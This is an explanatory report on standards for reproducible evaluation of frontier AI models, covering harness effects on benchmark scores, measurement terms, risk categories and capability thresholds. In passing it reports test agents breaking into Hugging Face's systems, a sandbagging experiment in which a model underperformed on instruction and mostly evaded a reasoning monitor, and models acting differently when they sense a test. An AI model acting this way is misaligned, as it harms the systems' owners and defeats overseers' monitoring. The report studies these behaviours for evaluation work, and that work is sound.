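# Standards for Reproducible Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

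## Why published test results need a shared standard

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers, government institutes and independent testing organisations evaluate them before and after release, and publish the results as evidence of what a model can do and what harm a person could do with it. Regulators, customers and other researchers rely on those results but usually have no way to repeat the tests. An evaluation standard would set out what an evaluator must decide, record and publish so that others could repeat the test and compare its result with those of other tests. Current practice falls well short of that. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible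 evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The same day the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general problem-solving, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by acting, then reach the goal in few moves. People can solve all of the games. Astra played the same games for both scores, but with a different harness each time. The harness is the software that connects the model to the game. A language model by itself keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model will use. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra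 carried forward only what it wrote in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stayed available.

The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. ARC Prize measured 62.7% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high". Its full results separate the two influences:

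| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses' scores differ by about 36 points at max reasoning effort and about 80 points at low effort. Changing the effort moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but by barely three with the other. No fixed correction can therefore convert one harness's scores into the other's, and readers need to know the effort setting as well as the harness to interpret a Standard score.

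ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. Someone choosing between suppliers might want the Standard score, while a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's features switched on has more use for the Provider Adapter score. If a report says only that "Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3", neither of them can tell which harness produced the result.

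Astra's 99.9% score spread without any mention of the harness used. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage widely compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score, whereas the mixed comparison suggests nearly thirteen times. TNW, a technology news site, admitted that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9% in its introduction without mentioning the harness in that sentence. Yet OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, having published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) five weeks earlier about the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction. Nobody had hidden the test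 conditions, but they were left out as the number was repeated, and no convention required anyone to include them.

### The terms of a test

Describing such a case precisely takes seven words.

| Term | Meaning | In the ARC-AGI-3 case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | a planned test of an AI model or system, made to support or refute a stated claim about it | ARC Prize's test of how well Astra learns unfamiliar games |
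| Benchmark | a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Item | one question or task in a benchmark | one game |
| Trial | one attempt by the model at one item | Astra playing one game once |
| Run | one complete pass of a model through a benchmark under one protocol | Astra playing the whole set at max effort with the Standard harness |
| Harness | the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory handling and the loop that lets it act | Standard or Provider Adapter |
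| Protocol | the full written set of choices that define a run, from prompt and harness to budget and scoring | harness, reasoning effort, scoring rule and every other setting |

Evaluators do not yet agree on basic terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and "testing run" for a battery of such sets. It acknowledges in a footnote that others call the set of tasks a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. If an evaluator reports "three runs", readers may not know whether this means three passes through one benchmark or three different batteries. Only repeated passes through the same benchmark would tell them something about chance variation. NIST asked commenters on its draft which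 terms the field should standardise.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Metrologists, who study measurement, have long dealt with the problem of whether a second test gives the same answer as the first. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the field's reference dictionary, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines two conditions for repeating a measurement. Under a *repeatability condition*, the same operators use the same procedure and measuring system in the same place, and measure again within a short time. Under a *reproducibility condition*, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ.

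Carried over to AI, repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats the same protocol under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement between results when another team, or the same team under changed conditions, measures the same thing. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), an international standard with the number 5725-1, treats the two as the ends of one scale: variation is smallest when every influence stays constant and largest when the influences are free to vary. A textbook formula that Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes from analytical chemistry puts the relation in numbers:

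s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of results within one laboratory, s_L² is the variance that differences between laboratories add, and s_R is the standard deviation a reader should expect across laboratories. Suppose a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1 point when one team repeats the test, and differences between teams add a standard deviation of 4 points. Then s_R is the square root of 17, or about 4.1 points. A team that only repeats its own run would measure about a quarter of that spread and could not detect the rest.

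The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% was not a failure of reproducibility by ISO's definition, because ISO requires the same method in every laboratory, and a different harness is a different method. The JCGM defines the term more loosely and lets the measuring systems follow different procedures, but it adds in a note that a specification should give "the conditions changed and unchanged, to the extent practical". For AI testing, that note is more useful than the choice of term. ARC Prize followed it in effect when it labelled every score with harness and effort.

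Computing has used the same words differently, and at one point swapped their meanings. In the early 1990s, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout called a computational result reproducible if running the same software on the same data produced it again. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, at first reserved "reproducibility" for results that another team obtained with tools it had built itself. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other fields. A "Results Reproduced" badge from before mid-May 2020 therefore certifies something different from one awarded after the change. ACM limited the confusion by putting a version number on each badge. A standard for AI evaluation would need version numbers too, because the metrologists' vocabulary is also being revised. ISO/IEC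 opened the ballot on a draft of the next edition in April 2026.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what the claim is about, and repeating the test does not establish it. Precision, as ISO defines it, depends only on random errors and has no relation to the true value. A model might score 90% on a multiple-choice virology test in every run at every laboratory. That agreement would not show that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work, because choosing the right answer and correcting a failed experiment are different abilities. Evaluators usually distinguish construct validity (whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure) from external validity (whether the result holds outside the test).

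A chemist can often measure a method's bias directly by testing it on a sample whose value other laboratories have already established. No such reference sample exists for an AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon, so an evaluator has to argue that the test is valid, with reasons a reader can dispute. A high score may also not justify a broader claim about a model. ARC Prize declined to say that Astra has artificial general intelligence, even at a score of 99.9%. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not take them to represent the open-endedness of the real world.

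### What an outside reader has to go on

Unlike a chemist who doubts a published experiment, most readers of an AI evaluation cannot repeat it themselves. At ARC Prize's recorded costs, testing one model on one benchmark with the twelve combinations of harness and effort comes to about $358,000. Secrecy is also an obstacle. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, lists material that evaluators should keep from the public: questions about weapons or cyberattacks that could do harm, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and test items that would lose their value if they leaked into later models' training data. These are good reasons for secrecy, and they apply most strongly to the dangerous capabilities that the public has most cause to ask about.

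Readers have only the published wording to establish whether two results concern the same risk, level of ability, model and conditions. Two developers might each report that a model does not reach a "high" level of biological risk. One may mean that the model gives novices no real help with known pathogens, while the other means that it gives experts no help with new ones. One may have tested the version on sale and the other an earlier version. If the reports don't specify these details, the two statements will appear to agree but may describe different things.

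Published records seldom answer even the simplest of the four questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric it examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that a second team would need to repeat the test. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the data came from a shared repository and a setting may count as missing if a developer published it elsewhere but no contributor copied it over. The other findings do not depend on this. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Some of that variation will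 be error and some will come from legitimate differences in protocol, but nobody can tell how much comes from each without the settings.

One remedy would be for everyone to test in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute expects agreement among institutes to make evaluations easier to compare (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). However, identical settings can produce an unfair comparison, because a prompt that suits one model badly shows little about that model's ability. The International Network wants scoring to be comparable in every case, but lets evaluators adapt prompts and settings to each model when they are measuring the best it can do. ISED adds that overly rigid rules invite developers to game them. Describing tests in identical terms avoids these problems, since two evaluators with good reasons to use different harnesses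 can still name them in the same way. A common language is the part of a standard with the strongest case behind it, and it has to come before any decision about which settings to share.

### Standards, guidance, company policy and law

People use "standard" loosely for several kinds of document. A technical standard contains definitions and requirements that a recognised body has adopted through a set procedure. They are precise enough for an outsider to check whether someone has met them. For example, a named committee prepared ISO 5725-1, which numbers each term and, in its 2023 edition, lists the changes from the 1994 edition. ISO 5725-1 would not work for frontier AI as written, because it covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, and many safety evaluations produce a yes-or-no finding or an expert's written judgement.

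The NIST draft and the Network's document are guidance, which recommends but doesn't require, so an evaluator can follow either in part. A company policy, such as a developer's own framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it. Laws bind developers whether or not they agree, but legislators tend to state aims and leave the method to others. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between guidance and law. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their legal duties, and it requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. For that requirement to mean the same thing in every laboratory, a technical standard has to define what counts as reproducing a result.

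### Nine decisions

Such a standard has to settle nine decisions. They follow the order of the work, because each one depends on those before it. For example, ARC Prize had to say which question it wanted to answer before it could choose between its two harnesses.

1. The claim. Which kind of harm is at issue, and what exactly will the evaluation support or refute about the model?
2. The threshold. Which level of ability matters, and what test result would show that the model has reached it?
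3. The benchmark. Which items, in which version, bear on the claim, and could the model have met them in training?
4. The protocol. Which harness, tools, effort, budget and scoring rule will the evaluator use?
5. The repeated runs. How many times will the same laboratory repeat the test, and what must a second laboratory do to confirm it?
6. The uncertainty. What range belongs beside the score? The answer depends on whether the score describes these items only or the larger population of similar questions, a distinction that NIST draws between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".
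7. The confidence statement. How strongly does all the evidence together support the conclusion, and for what reasons?
8. The report. What must the evaluator publish, what may it withhold, and who gets to see the withheld part?
9. The comparison. When a new version of the model arrives, which conditions have to stay the same before anyone may set its score beside the old one?

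## Stating the risk category and the claim to be tested

Risk categories such as "cyber risk" and "biological risk" cannot be true or false, so an evaluator needs to turn them into claims that a test result could count against. Each claim should specify five things: the harm, the actor who would cause it, the capability or behaviour involved, the form of the AI system under test, and what the claim leaves out.

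Developers settle some of these in their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It applies to AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. This threshold specifies the harm and the actor, but not the baseline for judging "significantly help". The threshold for novel weapons is more exact. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, where the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Because the two thresholds concern different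 actors, a report of "significant biological risk" has to specify which threshold it means.

Evaluators also need to define the ability they intend to measure, which researchers call the measurement construct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to define it in operational terms, state its scope and exclusions, and measure its components separately. Skill at cyberattack, for example, includes finding a flaw, writing a program that exploits it, and spreading from one machine to the next. Two models with opposite strengths could have the same average score but pose different dangers. The Network also warns that automatic scoring draws evaluators towards tasks a machine can mark. It is safer to write the definition before looking at benchmarks, because evaluators otherwise tend to define the ability as whatever the available benchmark measures.

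The system under test usually takes one of three forms. A bare model only answers prompts. A model with tools runs inside a harness that lets it search, run commands or write files. A product is the service that customers use, with its filters, account checks and monitoring. A product's refusal is no evidence that the bare model lacks the ability, which matters if someone steals the model or gets past the filters. Success with the safeguards off does not show that an ordinary customer could achieve the same result. The Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

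### Capability, propensity, safeguard strength and uplift

A **capability** claim is about what a system can do when the evaluator tries hard to get it to perform. The evaluator works on the prompts and tools first, and usually wants the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that can't do it. Taking over a test network once shows that a model is able to, but even a hundred failures may be due to a poor harness. Any claim of inability therefore has to include how hard the evaluator tried.

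A **propensity** claim is about how likely a system is to behave in a certain way when nobody is steering it towards that behaviour. Coaching the model is appropriate in a capability test but would invalidate a propensity test. The evaluator needs to test the system in a range of realistic situations and count how often the behaviour occurs. Models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and the Network cautions that this can happen even if the model's output never mentions being tested.

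Events in the summer of 2026 showed why an agent's capability and its adherence to its operators' limits need separate tests. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed that incident separately from the early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A benchmark of hacking skill can help assess Astra's level, but it does not measure whether an agent will keep to the targets its operators set.

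A **safeguard** claim is about whether protections stop someone trying to get past them. The result depends on the attacker as much as on the product, so the claim has to state the attacker's skill, time and access. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their restrictions are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking", that is, with inputs that get a model to ignore them. A method that keeps working would refute this claim but a single lucky bypass would not, so the test has to check whether a bypass can be repeated.

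A **human uplift** claim compares people who have the AI system with people who don't. It must specify what the comparison group may use. The Network gives internet search as an example, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the AI models of 2023. The baseline matters because the same product might show large uplift over a search engine but almost none over today's freely available models.

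Most conclusions about risk need more than one kind of claim. The chapter on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims that their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is about capability. Claims 2 to 4 mainly concern propensity, and claims 5 and 6 concern whether safeguards would limit the harm. A reader who distrusts the evidence on propensity can still weigh the other claims. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, differs from these because more tests of the model cannot settle it. Refuting it requires identifying a danger that Anthropic missed.

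### From "cyber risk" to one sentence

Suppose an evaluator has to report on the "cyber risk" of a new model. That term could cover fraud, data theft, or an attack on a power grid, and no single test covers them all. The evaluator therefore picks one harm, in this case an intruder taking over a small company's internal network.

The actor is a person who can start a program but has no training in breaking into computers. Since this person could contribute little to the attack, the evaluator tests the model with no human help after the first instruction. The capability is getting from one employee's ordinary account to administrator control of the whole network. The evaluator records each component (finding a weak machine, exploiting it, collecting passwords, moving to the next machine) separately, so that a failed attempt still shows how far the model got. The system is the model with tools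 and with its safeguards switched off, because the evaluator wants to know what the model could do if somebody removed them.

That leaves the exclusions. A simulated network without security staff cannot support a conclusion about a defended one, and known software flaws cannot show whether the model discovers unknown ones. The claim then reads:

*The 1 September snapshot of the model, with a command line, standard security tools and its safeguards switched off, can gain administrator control of a simulated, undefended 20-machine office network containing only publicly known flaws, starting from one employee's account and without human help after the first instruction.*

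The sentence is clumsy, but each phrase prevents a misreading. It leaves out the success rate and the budget, which belong in the threshold and the protocol. If the model succeeds, the evaluator may say that it can attack networks of this kind, but would need another test to say that it can take down a bank.

The same scenario yields the other kinds of claim, each with its own experiment:

- Propensity: when its instructions permit it to examine one named machine, the agent also attacks others.
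- Safeguard strength: a skilled tester with 40 hours and an ordinary customer account can get the released product to carry out the takeover.
- Human uplift: people without security training complete the takeover more often with the released product than with internet search alone.

### The categories in current use

Evaluators usually take the risk category from a developer's policy or from a regulator, and the lists differ. The four most important texts are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025; Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy of its Google DeepMind laboratory, version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026; and the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), dated 10 July 2025, which lists the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In August 2026, *OpenAI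 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of OpenAI's framework was on the way.

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. OpenAI's "tracked" categories are the ones it currently focuses on. Its "research" categories are areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

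| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | tracked | two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | part of CBRN | part of CBRN |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | research | none | part of CBRN | part of CBRN |
| Cyberattack | tracked | none | yes | yes, as "cyber offence" |
| Manipulation of people | none | none | yes | yes |
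| Automated AI research | tracked, as "AI self-improvement" | yes, within "automated R&D" | yes, as machine-learning R&D | a possible source of loss of control |
| AI acting against human control | research, under several headings | "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" | yes, as misalignment | "loss of control" |

Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for cyberattack, so OpenAI's finding on Astra's cyber level cannot be compared with an equivalent finding under that policy. Anthropic limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other concerns elsewhere, so the omission doesn't mean the company ignores cyberattack.

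Two developers moved in opposite directions on manipulation within half a year. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk by other means, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. In September, Google added "harmful manipulation" to its own. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google meant models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

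Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. This framework covers cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has two lists of risk categories, and "assessed under OpenAI's framework" could refer to either.

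Even when the lists use the same term, they may define it differently. Anthropic's "automated R&D" covers energy, robotics and weapons development in principle, but the company currently tests only AI research. Anthropic also changed the definition in July 2026. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress the same. Its reports from before and after that date could therefore use the same heading for slightly different questions.

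The categories for AI acting against human control vary even more. The EU Code's "loss of control" covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Anthropic's category depends partly on how people use the system, because it covers only systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model might fall within it when running experiments inside an AI company but would not when drafting letters for a law firm. A claim in this area therefore has to describe the deployment as well as the model.

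Developers also define "catastrophic" differently. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes the term from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses the word in what it calls the plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic by the Californian definition but probably not by Anthropic's.

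### One list, or a published correspondence

A standards body could write a single list of categories and ask everyone to report under it. Readers would then find results in the same place in every report, and an empty heading would show that a developer had not tested for something. OpenAI's second framework suggests that developers will adopt an outside list when the law gives them a reason. The drawback is that they may keep their own lists as well, as OpenAI did. The standards body would also have to settle disputes that developers have not, such as whether automated AI research is a danger in its own right or one route to loss of control.

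The alternative is to let developers keep their own lists and publish a mapping between them. For each pair of categories, the mapping would record whether they match, one is broader, they overlap, or there is no counterpart. For example, Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons would be recorded as narrower than the EU Code's CBRN category. This keeps older reports usable and shows differences that a common heading might hide.

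The drawback is upkeep, since developers revise their policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies, but the versions it uses for Anthropic (2.2) and Google (3.0) are out of date. Anthropic issued five further versions between February and July 2026, and four of them changed how it defines at least one threshold. Google's change was easy to miss because Google DeepMind (2025) only added a passage to its blog post about the previous version. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, notes that version 3.1 was the only one to appear without a press release.

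Comparing twelve developers' category lists pair by pair takes 66 comparisons, whereas mapping each list to one short reference list takes twelve. Each developer can also update its own entry whenever it revises its policy. The most practical choice is therefore to use a common list for finding and matching results, while leaving developers free to organise their own work differently. The EU Code's four categories are a reasonable starting point because OpenAI already reports against them, although automated AI research probably needs its own entry. The mapping should also cover individual claims, since two evaluations under "cyber offence" may differ in actor, system and exclusions.

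A fixed list of risk categories can miss new risks. Anthropic made a related point about tests in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance: "Predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". A list can also keep categories that no longer serve their purpose. In the same policy revision, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that copy themselves and adapt without human help, because it had concluded that reaching that threshold did not justify stronger safeguards.

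This is a good argument against a fixed list, but a standard can include a procedure for changing its list, and parts of such a procedure already exist. The EU Code names four risks and sets out a process by which developers must look for others that their model might pose. Anthropic commits to publishing its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. OpenAI places suspected risks in provisional "research categories" while it develops threat models and tests for them. To become a tracked category, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring measurability keeps untestable entries off the main list, but a common standard should not require it for provisional entries, because the newest dangers often cannot be measured yet.

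Keeping the list current is the harder problem, because formal standards take years to revise and Anthropic's policy changed five times in six months. The list could sit in a register outside the main text, with a version number and date on every change. ISO handles country codes this way. When South Sudan became independent in 2011, the agency that maintains the codes added "SS" within weeks, two years before the next edition of the standard. Evaluators could propose new entries, and until an entry was accepted, they would report the finding as uncategorised and write out the five parts of the claim in full.

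## Defining a threshold that a test can decide

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires specified action. Without one, showing that a model can take over a simulated office network does not establish how often it must succeed before its developer has to act. Because developers write their thresholds in words and tests produce numbers, an evaluator connects the two by choosing an indicator (a measurable test result that serves as evidence about the threshold), setting a cut-off value for it, and specifying what action follows from the outcome.

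### From words to action

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and risks that accompanied the model's release, links a threshold for biological weapons to specific test questions. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The company can't test this directly, because no responsible laboratory would let novices try to make a dangerous pathogen. Instead, it tests for the laboratory skills that novices are likely to lack, especially the tacit knowledge people gain by doing the work and the ability to find out why an experiment failed. It uses four sets of questions about laboratory work as indicators.

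OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some requests in this area, so it also calculated an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | Cut-off and where it comes from | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
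| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80%, the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the cut-off, so it treated Astra as High and kept the safeguards that level requires.

Every step in this reasoning is a judgement. OpenAI describes the bottleneck as a hypothesis. If novices fail mostly because they lack materials or money, a model that answers troubleshooting questions well will not change much. Using questions as an indicator assumes that someone who receives a good answer can carry it out at the bench. The cut-offs assume that the relevant level is the 80th percentile of experts, rather than the average expert or the best. They are also based on few people. Even if OpenAI had drawn its 12 scientists at random from all such experts, there would be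 a 7% chance that every one of them scored below the true 80th percentile. Finally, someone had to decide that three results out of four were enough, although OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart.

A cut-off can look exact even when its link to the threshold rests on judgment. OpenAI's next level up, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In one of its four indicators, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of SHP2, a harmless human protein. The cut-off is an average R² of 0.60, where 1 means perfect prediction, and Astra's best result was 0.40. OpenAI says this cut-off was difficult to set and drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The figure is therefore an opinion about how well a model would have to predict SHP2 activity before it might help design a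 pathogen.

Readers can dispute these judgements because OpenAI published them, and a standard should require every developer to publish theirs. It should also require developers to record and date each cut-off before the test, since anyone who already knows the score can choose a cut-off that gives the result they want.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

If an attack requires a certain skill and the model cannot supply it, the model cannot enable the attack. If the model can supply the skill, other obstacles may remain. A test of a necessary skill can therefore rule out a capability but cannot confirm it. To confirm it, an evaluator needs a test that closely resembles the harmful act.

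*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common methods. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the developer can usually stop there. A higher score proves little, because the comparison doesn't establish the level at which danger begins.

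A bottleneck assessment, such as OpenAI's four sets of questions, tests for a skill that experts believe attackers need. If a novice using the model still performs far below expert level, the bottleneck probably remains. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this reasoning fails if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck. A model that is poor at devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in another way, and an attacker could combine two models that each have a skill the other lacks.

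A threat simulation acts out a substantial part of the attack with safe substitutes, for instance by having novices carry out a sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model. Success is the best available evidence that the model has the capability, but failure is harder to interpret because a small sample or an unrealistic set-up can hide a real effect.

The purpose of the test also determines how to treat refusals. Counting them as correct suits a rule-out, because it assumes the worst about what the model knows. It would be misleading in a rule-in, because it credits the model with answers it never gave. Astra's two scores on the tacit-knowledge test, 63.3% and 90.0%, lie on opposite sides of the 80% cut-off, so the test neither ruled the capability out nor ruled it in. OpenAI cautiously treated the cut-off as crossed.

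Ruling out a capability also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back in the real tests. But it shows that a low score is only slightly more credible when a monitor finds no deliberate errors.

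### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human guidance, find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-protected critical systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

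On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

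The designation followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra's benchmark results alone could not have settled whether the designation applied. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A perfect score does not show how much more a model can do, and some of the success may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while working on them it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

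Tests led by human experts came closer to the wording of the threshold. Working against a hardened browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. Such results are good rule-in evidence because they are hard to produce by accident and easy to check by seeing whether the commands run. But they cover only two kinds of target, a browser and an operating system, while the definition requires "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI also did not explain in *Path to Astra* how much the experts steered the model, which matters because the threshold excludes human intervention. The designation is a reasonable judgement from strong demonstrations, but it did not follow directly from applying the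 definition.

A standard should include three outcomes for a threshold (ruled out, undecided and reached) and state an action for each. OpenAI had attached an action to "cannot rule out", so it applied stronger controls 25 days before the designation. With only two outcomes, reached or not reached, it could have continued as before until it had proof. If later tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, the company would have lost some weeks of work.

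Acting on the final outcome also has drawbacks, some of which affect customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A threshold set too low would cause such disruption without a matching reduction in risk.

### Which thresholds a stranger could test

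Only some threshold definitions would let a competent outsider with the right access decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). Its threshold for AI research is a sustained twofold acceleration.

| Threshold | Evidence that would decide it | Obstacles for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
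| OpenAI, High cyber | the model completes whole attacks on realistic, reasonably hardened networks | access without safeguards; disputes over "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems | access without safeguards; disputes over "many" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | people with basic training do much better with the model than without it | the cost of a trial; safe substitutes for the real steps; no figure for "significantly" |
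| Anthropic, CB-2 | an expert team achieves with AI what would otherwise take a rare specialist | no safe or affordable trial of pandemic-scale weapons development |
| Anthropic, AI research | progress runs at twice its earlier pace and stays there | internal company data; no record of the pace without AI |

The cyber thresholds are the easiest to show a model has reached, because anyone who can run a working exploit can confirm that it works. However, an outside tester would need special permission. OpenAI obtained its published benchmark results with Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, and not with the version that ordinary customers use. Showing that a model has not reached either cyber level is much harder, because failed attacks, however many, don't prove that a better-equipped tester would also fail.

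CB-1 is easier to test than CB-2, even though CB-2 describes its actor and baseline in more detail. A laboratory can give harmless tasks to people with undergraduate science degrees, but it can't have several teams of leading researchers, each with millions of dollars, attempt a new pandemic weapon. Anyone judging CB-2 has to combine tests of separate skills with specialists' opinions, so two careful assessors could disagree without either making a mistake.

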